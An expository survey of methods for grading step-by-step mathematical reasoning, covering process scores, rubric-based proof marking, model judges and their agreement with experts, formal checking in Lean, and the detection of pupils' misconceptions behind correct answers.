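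ReasonEval, the method of Xia and colleagues, gives scores instead of verdicts. For each step $i$, a trained model estimates the probabilities of the three PRM800K labels, and the method computes

$$\text{validity}_i = p_i^{\text{positive}} + p_i^{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{redundancy}_i = p_i^{\text{neutral}}.$$

A step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 thus has a validity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.2. A solution's validity is that of its least valid step, and its redundancy is that of its most redundant step. When a threshold is used to pass or fail steps on validity, taking the lowest value gives the same result as the product rule, because the weakest step passes only if every step does. Averaging the step scores instead made the method worse at detecting flawed solutions.

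The redundancy scores are much less reliable. Solutions with redundant steps got higher redundancy scores than solutions without them only about 65% of the time. ReasonEval also gave high redundancy scores to a family of models that often restated the problem before solving it, which may be a good habit in a worked example for pupils.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, penalise early errors more than late ones, because a mistake near the start affects everything after it. They wrote a "skeleton" for each of 150 problems, a short list of the assertions that a correct solution needs, and had a model judge check each step against it. Their score, HCRS, is

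$$S = \max\left(0,\; \frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - P_{\text{length}} - P_{\text{early}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and $v_i$ is 1 if step $i$ passes. An error in the first step costs a further five points, and the deduction shrinks the later the first error comes. If the judge passes lines 2 and 3 of the equation and the skeleton also has three steps, the solution scores 6.7 − 5 = 1.7 out of 10.

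The length penalty is hard to defend in teaching. If the skeleton has $L$ steps, the solution has $N$, and $r = |N - L|/L$, the penalty is $4re^{r}$, capped at three points, and it is 50% larger for solutions that are too short. A writer who breaks a five-step argument into eight sound steps for a weaker pupil loses the full three points.

Comparing steps with a skeleton also seems to make a judge agree less with human markers. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, a judge that knew only the final answer scored 0.61, against 0.44 for one that used the skeleton, even though the human markers awarded up to seven of their ten points for covering the skeleton. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the judge without a skeleton is better at recognising valid solutions that differ from it. Adding the two penalties brought the scores slightly closer to the human ones. Some of that agreement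 is built in, because the human markers also had to deduct for early errors, though never more than one point.

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, measure how many of the required intermediate results a solution contains. Their benchmark, which now covers models released in 2026, has 150 engineering templates. Each is a short program that picks the numbers for a problem and computes every intermediate quantity, so the correct values, called milestones, are known exactly. If $M$ is the set of milestones and $R$ is the set that a response reaches, then

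$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|R|}{|M|}.$$

A response reaches a milestone if it contains a value within 0.5% of the milestone's, and a model judge checks the cases this matching misses. For the equation, the milestones might be the −6 from expanding the bracket and the final 11. The solution above contains neither, so its coverage is zero even though two of its three lines are valid. Coverage shows how much of the reference route a response follows, but a response can reach every milestone and still contain errors.

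### Slips that an answer check passes or punishes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, generate puzzles from invented facts and rules, which means a program can work out every correct intermediate result. In one puzzle, a model should have computed 4 × 6,475 − 67 + 80 = 25,913 but got 26,047. That is the result of adding 67 instead of subtracting it. The next step was

$$\min(88 \times 26{,}047 - 96,\; -69) = -69.$$

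The correct number also gives a minimum of −69, so the mistake doesn't change the answer. The answer scored 1, while the process scored 0.6 because three of the five steps earned credit. The last step apparently earned none because it used the wrong value.

In another puzzle, the model made what looks like the same kind of sign error, adding 48 instead of subtracting it. The error came in the last step, so no later step could mask it. The answer scored 0 and the process scored 5/6. An answer check therefore ranks the two solutions in the opposite order to the process score, only because of what came after the error.

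Process scoring can also be too strict about minor details. One response reached the right number but lost half its marks for citing fact 2 where the reference solution cites fact 3.

EngTrace shows both problems on a larger scale. For the four models with the lowest accuracy, wrong answers still contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, while chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these wrong answers contained every milestone. Engineers read 137 wrong answers from four models and traced most of them to calculation slips, though wrong formulas and set-ups were more common on the harder problems. A teacher would give many of these solutions most of the marks.

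A program also recalculated the arithmetic shown in solutions with correct answers. It found at least one error in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's solutions, 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 23.2% of those by Qwen3-235B, an older model. An expert was able to judge 189 of the flagged errors and confirmed 171 of them. The Qwen model showed about ten calculations per response and the DeepSeek model about three, so part of the difference comes from how much working each model shows. Students are better off seeing the working, even though it gives the program more to flag.

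The automatic checks missed most of the flaws. Gull and colleagues had three experts label each of 300 responses step by step. The arithmetic check and a model judge together found 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked in responses with correct answers. The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The arithmetic check flagged none of them, and each of four model judges flagged at most about a third. These are probably the worst errors to miss for a learner, because they will use the rule on the next problem.

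HCRS provides further evidence that correct answers can come with bad steps. Of 996 correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10. A solution whose steps all pass scores at least 7, so each of those 66 has at least one rejected step. Many others with a single rejected step will have scored above 3, so 6.6% understates the share of correct answers with flawed steps.

### Whether more accurate models write better steps

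Xia and colleagues found that a model's reasoning on hard problems does not necessarily improve at the same rate as its accuracy. They sampled 100 solutions to each MATH problem from ten models and used ReasonEval to estimate how many of the correct answers had a wrong step. One small model, WizardMath-7B-V1.1, got 31.0% of the answers right, and 16.7% of its correct answers had a wrong step. An older and much larger version, WizardMath-70B, got only 18.7% right, but almost the same share of its correct answers, 16.5%, had a wrong step. Across the ten models, this share fell from about 40% to about 20% as accuracy rose, and then levelled off.

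This evidence is weaker than it looks. The more accurate model solved additional problems, which were probably harder, and flawed reasoning is more common on hard problems. Its steps may well have improved on the problems that both models could solve. Human readers agreed closely with ReasonEval's estimates for two of the models, but the researchers had used those same readers' judgments to choose the threshold. All ten models are also very weak by current standards, as they scored 31% or less on a benchmark where scores are now above 96%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a gain in accuracy brings an equal gain in the quality of the steps.

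### Errors that build up over a long derivation

Step-level grading can also show why a model fails. Gao and colleagues took the university problems that Gemini 3 Flash could not solve and split each instructor's solution into small questions with checkable answers. For each question, they gave the model the original problem and the earlier questions with their answers. It usually got between 80% and 90% of these single steps right. Gao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in deriving correct intermediate results and keeping track of them over a long solution, rather than in carrying out single steps.

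But single-step errors at that rate could explain many of the failures without any further weakness. The instructors' solutions to the text problems have about eleven steps on average. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time, independently, it will complete eleven steps without an error in only

$$0.85^{11} \approx 17\%$$

of attempts.

Better evidence for the conclusion comes from a test in which the researchers gave the model some help. Giving it one intermediate question with its answer raised final accuracy nearly as much as giving it a long list of the questions leading up to that point without answers. Answers helped most in the middle of a solution, where the model has to combine several earlier results. These findings suggest that correct intermediate values help the model more than a plan does.

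Averaging the step scores hides this kind of failure, since a derivation with ten sound steps out of eleven scores 91% and may still end in a wrong answer. When Zheng and colleagues ranked 14 models by average step score, the worst model scored only 23% below the best. Under HCRS, which applies penalties, the gap was about 52%.

Gemini's own solutions had about 14% more steps than the instructors' on text problems and 18% more on problems with images. Gao and colleagues consider this inefficient because each extra step could introduce an error, though some students may need the extra steps.

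### Steps, routes and gaps

The score also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Xia and colleagues suggest splitting a solution at line breaks or full stops, while Zheng and colleagues make the models write in a fixed format. If the solution to the equation had an extra line, $3x - 2x - 2 = 5$, its average step score would rise from 67% to 75% without any change in the mathematics. ParaStepVerifier might instead merge lines this short, because they could fall below its 12-token limit. It could then report a mistake without identifying which line contains it.

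Comparing work with a reference solution also penalises students and models that solve the problem another way. EngTrace gives no credit for a milestone that a valid route skips. LogiNumSynth can credit other routes, and in one puzzle DeepSeek-R1 got full marks for a two-step route where the reference solution took five. A program can verify any route because each puzzle contains all the rules that apply, but school problems don't come with such a list. ParaStepVerifier needs no reference route, but it relies entirely on the checker's mathematical ability.

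Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones. Ling and colleagues point out that every step in a solution can look valid even when a necessary one is missing. Take a proof that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. A solution might show that the sum is even when $n$ is even, omit the case where $n$ is odd, and conclude that the claim always holds. That conclusion doesn't follow, so the step should fail. But when the claim is already known to be true, a checker can easily supply the missing case and pass the step. The PRMBench results fit this. Without the answer, the four models found the first error in 71% to 77% of the items with invalid logic or similar faults, but in only 48% to 59% of the items in a category that includes missing conditions.

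A step can also be valid and complete without showing the reader where it came from. To solve $x^2 + 6x = 7$, a solution might add 9 to both sides and write $(x+3)^2 = 16$. Any competent checker should pass this, but a pupil who hasn't seen the method before will wonder why the number is 9. Adding two lines to explain that half of 6 is 3 and that 3 squared is 9 would not improve the validity score, and under HCRS the solution could lose points for length.

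## Grading whole solutions and proofs

Under a step checker's product rule, one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. Examiners are more forgiving. They read the whole solution and mark it with a rubric, a written scheme that lists what earns or loses credit. The big mathematics olympiads score each full written proof from 0 to 7. Researchers have adopted this scale for language models, partly because many proof problems have no final answer to check.

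### How a proof earns its marks

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ProofBench dataset, built from 145 problems in six competitions. Three models each attempted every problem, and five experts marked the 435 solutions using a reference solution and a rubric.

One of the problems comes from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It concerns a polynomial $P$ that has $n$ different roots, none of them zero. Every factor of $P$ of a certain smaller degree $k$ has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and the contestant has to prove that $P$ has a root that is not a real number. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The rubric divides the seven points as follows:

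- 1 point for reducing the problem to the case $n = k + 1$
- 2 points for showing that two of the factors of degree $k$ have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a smaller factor has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that a polynomial with two zeros in a row cannot have only real and distinct roots ($x^3 - 1$, for example, has just one real root)

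A solution that stops after the second part gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last part gets at most 5. One that only works through examples gets no points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. They used each rubric as a guide rather than a checklist, so a valid proof that took a different approach could still score 7. This is fairer than comparing every step with one reference solution, but it relies more on the marker's judgment.

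Expert markers don't always agree. In ProofBench, 41% of the solutions had more than one marker. These markers had practised together beforehand, but they still differed by at least two points on a seven-point scale 12.5% of the time.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, asked their markers only for a pass or a fail. The 13 markers had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, and they marked 5,062 proofs by six models in four weeks. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each marker is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, then

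$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives $p \approx 5\%$. The real error rate may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked an error, and when both markers overlook the same error, they agree.

Expert marking is also slow and unpleasant. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which paid experts spent two days at Harvard marking AI solutions to research problems. One mathematician it quotes calls this "kind of a painful, thankless task".

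### From under 5% to full marks

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO soon after the contest. The first models they tested averaged less than 5% of the marks. When they later extended the test to eleven models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher, at about 25%. Models of the same generation were already doing very well on the AIME, the contest students take to qualify for the USAMO.

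That contrast could arise because USAMO problems require proofs or because they are much harder than AIME problems. Dekoninck and colleagues separated these explanations by asking for proofs of 112 problems from the AIME and three similar contests. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, and markers passed a proof if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy on these problems. Requiring a valid proof as well cut Gemini's score by 8% but o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%, so roughly three in ten of o3's correct answers came without a valid proof. Part of the difference may be style. The researchers had told the models not to skip steps, and the markers were to assume that a model couldn't do any step it skipped. But a student can't follow a missing step even if the model could have supplied it.

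Grading rules and the choice of problems can also change which model scores higher. In ProofBench, which gave partial credit, o3 had the highest average score in five of the six competitions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Problem difficulty mattered at least as much as the choice of model. In the Open Proof Corpus, 95.7% of the best model's proofs were valid on AIME problems that it had answered correctly. On problems that asked for a proof from the start, the best model gave valid proofs for 92.0% of those from the Irish olympiad but only 18.0% of those from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the IMO chooses its problems. Only 114 of more than 1,700 invalid proofs included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

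AI systems from two Chinese companies scored 100% on the 2026 IMO, The Standard reported that July in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies were Huawei and Xiaohongshu, and Xiaohongshu sent its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for marking. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The IMO marks complete written proofs, so language models need not be much worse at writing proofs than at finding answers. The models of 2025 were, but the best systems closed that gap on this kind of problem in little more than a year.

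The gap has probably closed less evenly in the models students use, and in other subjects. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports how 48 experts marked five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every differential equations problem but on only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems, where a proof often has to construct a new object instead of following a standard method. Newer models have since replaced all five, but the spread between subjects is a reason not to assume that a score in one course applies to another.

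### Building a model judge

Because expert marking is so slow, researchers would like a model judge to do it. Validating a judge means comparing its marks with those of experts on the same proofs. Ma and colleagues used the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat y_i - y_i|,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the judge's score for proof $i$ and $y_i$ is the experts' score. They tested six judges and varied what each one received along with the problem and the proof. The table gives the error in points out of seven for five of them.

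| Judge | No extra material | Reference solution | Rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a rubric or reference solution, every judge scored too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. The rubric helped every judge more than the reference solution did, and only o3 gained from having both. A teacher who wants a model to mark homework should therefore probably write the rubric before the reference solution.

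The best version, ProofGrader, combines several readings of each proof and has an error of 0.926 points, about 13% of the full mark. An error that size could easily move a student across a grade boundary. ProofGrader is better at choosing between proofs than at scoring them. When it picked the best of 16 attempts at each problem, its picks averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the experts' picks and 2.48 for a simple pass/fail judge's.

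Passing or failing a proof is easier than giving it a score. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two people. Some of the other judges did worse than they would have by failing every proof. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, while failing every proof would have scored 64%, the share of proofs in the test that were invalid.

Four models judged both their own proofs and other models' proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own. This is a problem for a tutoring system in which a model checks its own worked solution before showing it to a pupil. A different model would probably check the solution more accurately.

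### Passing bad proofs and failing good ones

A single agreement figure doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. The experts in QEDBench passed 67.7% of the proofs, and of the seven judges tested, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, with 72.2%. The rates were close partly because some of its errors cancelled out. Of every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677. DeepSeek-V3 would fail about 83 of those and pass about 128 of the other 323, for a total of 722 passes.

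All seven judges passed many proofs that the experts had failed. The share ranged from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where they took marks off for omitting routine steps that the experts did not require.

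Precision and recall separate the kinds of mistake a judge makes when grading proofs. Here, precision is the share of passed proofs that are sound, and recall is the share of sound proofs that the judge passes.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared two ways of combining three cheap open models. The models judged 1,000 proofs of olympiad-style problems with access to a reference solution. Human markers had given 341 of the proofs a passing score of 6 or 7. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

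| Rule | Precision | Recall | Proofs passed | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges must agree to pass | 0.855 | 0.777 | 310 | 45 | 76 |
| Two of the three are enough | 0.744 | 0.912 | 418 | 107 | 30 |

The better rule depends on the use. A teacher who wants worked proofs to hand out should require all three judges to agree, because if they reject a sound proof, the model can just try again. Even then, human markers failed about one in seven of the proofs that the judges passed. The same rule would be harsh for marking students' work, since it would fail 22% of the sound proofs. The majority rule would fail only 9%, but it would give full or nearly full marks to many more students with a real gap in their argument.

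These judges passed a much smaller share of bad proofs than the judges in QEDBench did. Even the majority rule passed only about 16% of the proofs that the human markers had failed. The judges had a reference solution, which probably helped. QEDBench also includes many near misses, which have a sound structure and one subtle error and are hard to tell from correct proofs. A strong student's mistakes are likely to look more like these near misses than like a hopeless attempt at an olympiad problem.

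On a sample of 200 proofs, the best cheap judges agreed with human pass/fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. One of them cost about a hundredth as much, at 0.16 cents per proof, so a school could afford to run several judges. But Grayzel allowed them to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they couldn't award the 2 to 5 points of partial credit that many students' solutions deserve.

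### Reading the same proof five times

A model judge can give the same proof different marks on different readings. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, tested their judges on 90 proofs that people had marked. Scores from a single reading by one judge, a Nemotron model, had a correlation of 0.563 with the human marks, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Averaging five readings by the same judge raised the correlation to 0.726, close to the 0.742 that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved with one reading.

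The size of that rise allows a rough estimate of how inconsistent the judge is. If $r_1$ is the correlation for one reading and any two readings of the same proofs have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average of $k$ readings should have a correlation of

$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

with the human marks. The two figures for Nemotron give $\rho \approx 0.5$, so the judge's marks from one reading predict its own marks on the next reading only moderately well. With very many readings, the correlation with human marks would level off at about 0.8. Adding different judges is a cheaper way to get there. The average of Nemotron and two Gemini models reached 0.803.

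Averaging reduces only random errors. Some of the write-ups in the study contained no mathematics because the model had just copied out the problem repeatedly. Nemotron gave these write-ups 7 out of 7 on all five readings and called one a "complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof". Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 0. The 90 proofs used for validation included no write-ups like these, so the good correlation did not reveal this problem.

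Mahdavi and colleagues added a rule that uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro's score when Nemotron's is the highest and the three scores are at least four points apart. This lowered the correlation on the 90 proofs from 0.802 to 0.770, but they kept the rule, which was sensible. Students hand in blank pages, copied questions and half-finished work, and some will eventually try to get marks they haven't earned. A school should test a judge on all of these before trusting its marks.

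### What the marks reward

The rubrics in these studies reward valid and complete arguments and give little or no credit for clarity. On QEDBench's general six-level scale, a proof gets 1.0 if it is complete, correct and easy to follow, and 0.9 if it has one small oversight or doesn't fully justify a minor point. An actual mistake, even a small and isolated one, lowers the score to 0.75. A correct proof that is hard to follow doesn't meet the description for 1.0, so it presumably gets 0.9. If so, clarity is worth at most a tenth of the mark and doesn't affect the pass rate, since 0.9 counts as a pass.

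The rubrics for single problems may leave out clarity. One QEDBench problem is to prove that a certain path through a network exists. Full marks require correct definitions, an induction and consistent inequalities, but the solution may leave the final construction of the path implicit. None of the seven points in the USAMO rubric is for clarity either. Dekoninck and colleagues told the models that judges would look at "accuracy, thoroughness, and clarity", but their criteria for markers concern errors, gaps, unproved patterns and obscure theorems. Markers could also decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted, so some of the least readable proofs may never have received a mark.

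This is reasonable for a competition, which is meant to test who can prove things. Some of the rules also help readers, especially those against skipping calculations and calling difficult steps trivial. But two proofs with full marks can be very different as explanations. For example, the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. A proof by induction takes only a few lines, using $n^2 + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2$. Another proof builds a square of dots from L-shaped layers containing 1, 3, 5 and so on. Both would deserve 7 out of 7 if written out properly, but many pupils would see much more easily from the second why the result is true.

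Teachers also need a rubric that limits what a proof may assume. Suppose a class has to prove that $n^7 - n$ is always divisible by 7. Fermat's little theorem gives this in one line. That is fine for an expert, but it skips the exercise if the class hasn't learned the theorem. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two rubrics for each problem, one that allows experts' common knowledge and one restricted to the methods of the course. The choice of rubric made little difference to their judges' grading. The average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 under the expert rubric to 0.926 under the course rubric. For GPT-5.2 Pro as judge, the correlation with the experts' marks was 0.69 under one and 0.67 under the other.

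Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge largely ignores such limits. The correlations are weak evidence for that. The experts marked only with the expert rubric, so their marks can't show whether the judge applied the course rubric properly. Better evidence is that the experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem in place of the main derivation, even though their rubric didn't specifically require the deduction. A teacher who wants to enforce the limits of a course should test the judge on a few solutions that break them.

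### What Lean certifies

With a proof checker, no judge has to decide whether a proof is valid. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small core program then checks that every inference follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the code passes, the theorem holds as stated in the code.

Someone still has to check that the statement in the code matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the author chooses the wrong type of number, the code may prove a different and perhaps much easier claim. A paper that accompanies the code can also contain errors, because Lean checks only the code.

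In 2025, AI models were much worse at formal proof than at ordinary written proof. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best specialised model they compared formally proved less than 19% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid written proofs for almost 83% of a sample from the same set. They also mention that Seed-Prover, a private agentic system, reached 50% with formal proofs. According to Grayzel, AlphaProof has reached IMO medal level, but most proofs will still be marked in ordinary language until formal checking covers the breadth of research mathematics.

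Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether anyone can learn from it. Ma and colleagues describe formal mathematics as detached from the ordinary language in which most people teach the subject. For example, a single Lean command, `linarith`, can prove that $x$ must be 11 in the school equation $3(x-2) = 2x + 5$. The command finds the derivation itself, and the file shows none of the algebra. A pupil who forgot to multiply the 2 by 3 and got 7 would learn that the answer is wrong, but not where the mistake was.

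## Detecting flawed reasoning in students' work

A tutor has to produce sound solutions and also judge how a student reached an answer. A wrong answer shows that something needs attention, but a student can also reach a right answer by using a wrong rule. A tutor that checks only answers will miss that error and tell the student that the work is correct.

### The correct answer trap

Suppose a pupil works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 to get 3, then answers −3 "since there are negatives". The answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) uses this example to introduce a failure it calls the correct answer trap, in which a model overlooks a misconception because the answer is right.

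A pupil may calculate $(-a)-(-b)$, for positive $a$ and $b$, by subtracting the smaller of $a$ and $b$ from the larger and putting a minus sign in front. This rule gives $-|a-b|$, while the correct answer is $b-a$. The two agree whenever $a \ge b$, or about half the time, so the pupil will get full marks on a worksheet where $a$ is always larger than $b$. This makes the rule much harder to expose than cancelling digits in fractions, which works for only four fractions in 360.

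*Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Eedi, a British mathematics platform that sometimes asks pupils to explain their answer to a multiple-choice question. Trained raters, mostly students with tutoring experience, labelled explanations for 15 questions using rubrics that list the likely errors for each. Some of these errors, such as forgetting to simplify a fraction, are incomplete work rather than misconceptions. A single explanation also can't show that a pupil applies a wrong rule across problems, so the labels are best read as signs of a possible misconception.

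Imran and Bulathwela analysed 20,964 labelled responses. About 60% had a correct answer and sound reasoning, 38% had a wrong answer and a visible misconception, and the remaining 343 responses had a correct answer but flawed reasoning. The public version of the data also has a "Neither" label for vague or irrelevant explanations, according to *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026). Imran and Bulathwela's three groups leave out that label, so real classwork is probably harder to judge.

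Two of the 15 questions account for 245 of the 343 cases (71%). One is (−8) − (−5), and the other asks for $A$ in $A/10 = 9/15$, where a pupil who just subtracts 9 from 15 gets 6, the correct answer. By contrast, a pupil who reads the $2y$ in $2y = 24$ as a two-digit number with a missing digit will answer 4, and checking the answer key will reveal the mistake.

Both of the vulnerable questions test a procedure, but they are vulnerable because their numbers happen to make a common wrong rule give the right answer. With those two questions excluded, flawed reasoning behind correct answers was no more common on procedural questions than on conceptual ones.

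### What the models detect

The researchers tested several models on 61 of these cases held out from the training data. T5, a small model trained on other Eedi responses, detected 57%, while Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% without that training. T5 was almost perfect at recognising responses with wrong answers, so its weakness was in judging the explanations. An exploratory analysis of which words influenced the classifications fits this. The answer had more influence than the explanation in the cases T5 missed, but less in those it detected.

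A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, also detected 84% of the cases, but it wrongly flagged nearly 45% of the responses with sound reasoning, compared with 6% for Gemini.

With only 61 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's detection rate runs from 72% to 91%. Most of the cases probably come from the same two questions, so the test provides little evidence of how well Gemini would detect other wrong rules.

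A second test drew on PRM800K, the set of model-written solutions with human labels on each step. Gemini detected reasoning errors in 93.5% of 200 flawed solutions with wrong answers, but in only 83% of 200 flawed solutions with correct answers. A correct answer seems to make errors harder to detect in competition mathematics too, though these were not students' solutions.

High average scores can hide this weakness. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a competition to classify the Eedi explanations. More than 1,850 teams took part, and the best scored above 0.948 out of 1. If correct answers with flawed reasoning make up 1.6% of responses, a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 0.016. The competition also used the same 15 questions for training and testing, so its scores don't show how the models would handle a new question.

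### How many flags would be false

Most correct answers are sound, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than detections. Suppose 16 of every 1,000 correct answers rest on a misconception. Gemini would catch about 13 of them. It would also wrongly flag 6% of the 984 sound answers, or about 59, so only 13 of its 72 flags would be right.

That is 4.4 false alarms per detection, close to the 4.3 that Imran and Bulathwela report. But their 1.6% figure for flawed reasoning is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers. An answer key already catches the wrong answers, so a school would need to screen only the correct ones, and flawed cases make up a larger share of those. A follow-up paper, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), reports 61 flawed cases among the 2,282 correct answers in the full test set, or 2.7%.

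If $p$ is the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of sound answers that the model wrongly flags, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{detections}} = \frac{f(1-p)}{d\,p}.$$

With $p = 0.027$, $d = 0.836$ and $f = 0.06$, the ratio is about 2.6, noticeably better than the published figure.

The 6% is uncertain because it comes from a sample with only about 300 sound answers. In the follow-up, Gemini had a different prompt and judged all 2,221 sound answers in the test set. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of them and detected 70.5% of the flawed cases, or 4.6 false alarms per detection. Gemma 4, an open model small enough to run on ordinary computers, detected 84% but had about eight false alarms per detection.

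Imran and Bulathwela conclude that this kind of screening isn't viable on its own. That is right if the software tells pupils directly that they have a misconception, but it could still save a teacher a lot of time. At the rates in the first study, 200 correct answers would produce about 16 flags, of which four or five would be genuine, and the model would miss about one case. The teacher would then read 16 explanations instead of 200, which many would prefer.

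The choice of questions matters even more than the choice of model. If the correct answers were divided evenly among the 15 questions, about 14% of the correct answers to the two vulnerable questions would have flawed reasoning, compared with under 1% for the other thirteen. If Gemini's error rates were also the same on every question, it would raise about 0.4 false alarms for each case of flawed reasoning it detected on the two vulnerable questions, and about eight on the other thirteen. A school could therefore screen only the questions on which a common wrong rule gives the right answer.

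### Finding the student's first mistake

To help a student, a tutor also needs to find where the reasoning went wrong. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors with Large Language Model Tutors* (2024), Daheim and colleagues introduced a test of this with 1,002 incorrect solutions to grade-school word problems, each labelled with the first wrong step. They also found that a model gave more reliable hints if it checked the student's solution first.

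In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used this set and 2,077 flawed solutions from PRM800K to test what helps a model find the first mistake. In one problem, a space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the student must find the total number of kitchens. The student writes $3(19 + x) = 72$, correctly finds that $x = 5$, and then answers 5, forgetting that $x$ is the number of kitchens in one cylinder. The reference solution starts by dividing 72 by 3 and never uses an $x$, so it is hard to compare with the student's work line by line.

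The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the student's solution first, using the reference solution but keeping the student's method. In this case the rewritten version has the same first five steps as the student's, followed by $3x = 15$. The difference between the two versions shows where the mistake is.

The table gives the share of solutions in which each model found the first wrong step.

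| Model | Word problems: no solution given (%) | With reference (%) | With corrected version (%) | PRM800K: no solution given (%) | With reference (%) | With corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
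| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The corrected version helped the weakest general model, Llama 3 70B, most on the word problems. On those problems, it made almost no difference to LearnLM, which Google built for teaching.

Qwen2.5 72B Math, a model specialised in solving problems, did much worse with the corrected version. In one problem, James will be 35 in five years and Matt will then be twice his age. The student, solving for Matt's current age $x$, writes $2(x+5) = 35$ instead of $x + 5 = 70$. Qwen's correction only rearranges the student's equation to $x + 5 = 35/2$, then adds invalid steps until it reaches the reference answer of 65. Yet Qwen solves the same problem correctly when it starts from scratch.

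Across the models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the student's mistake. This may be partly because most of the models could solve nearly all the grade-school problems, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, Qwen shows that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at assessing someone else's solution.

The type of mistake also affected how well the models located it. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to point to a step well after the real error. A tutor that did this might correct a line of algebra when the student needed to reread the question.

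All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

### Reading pupils' handwriting

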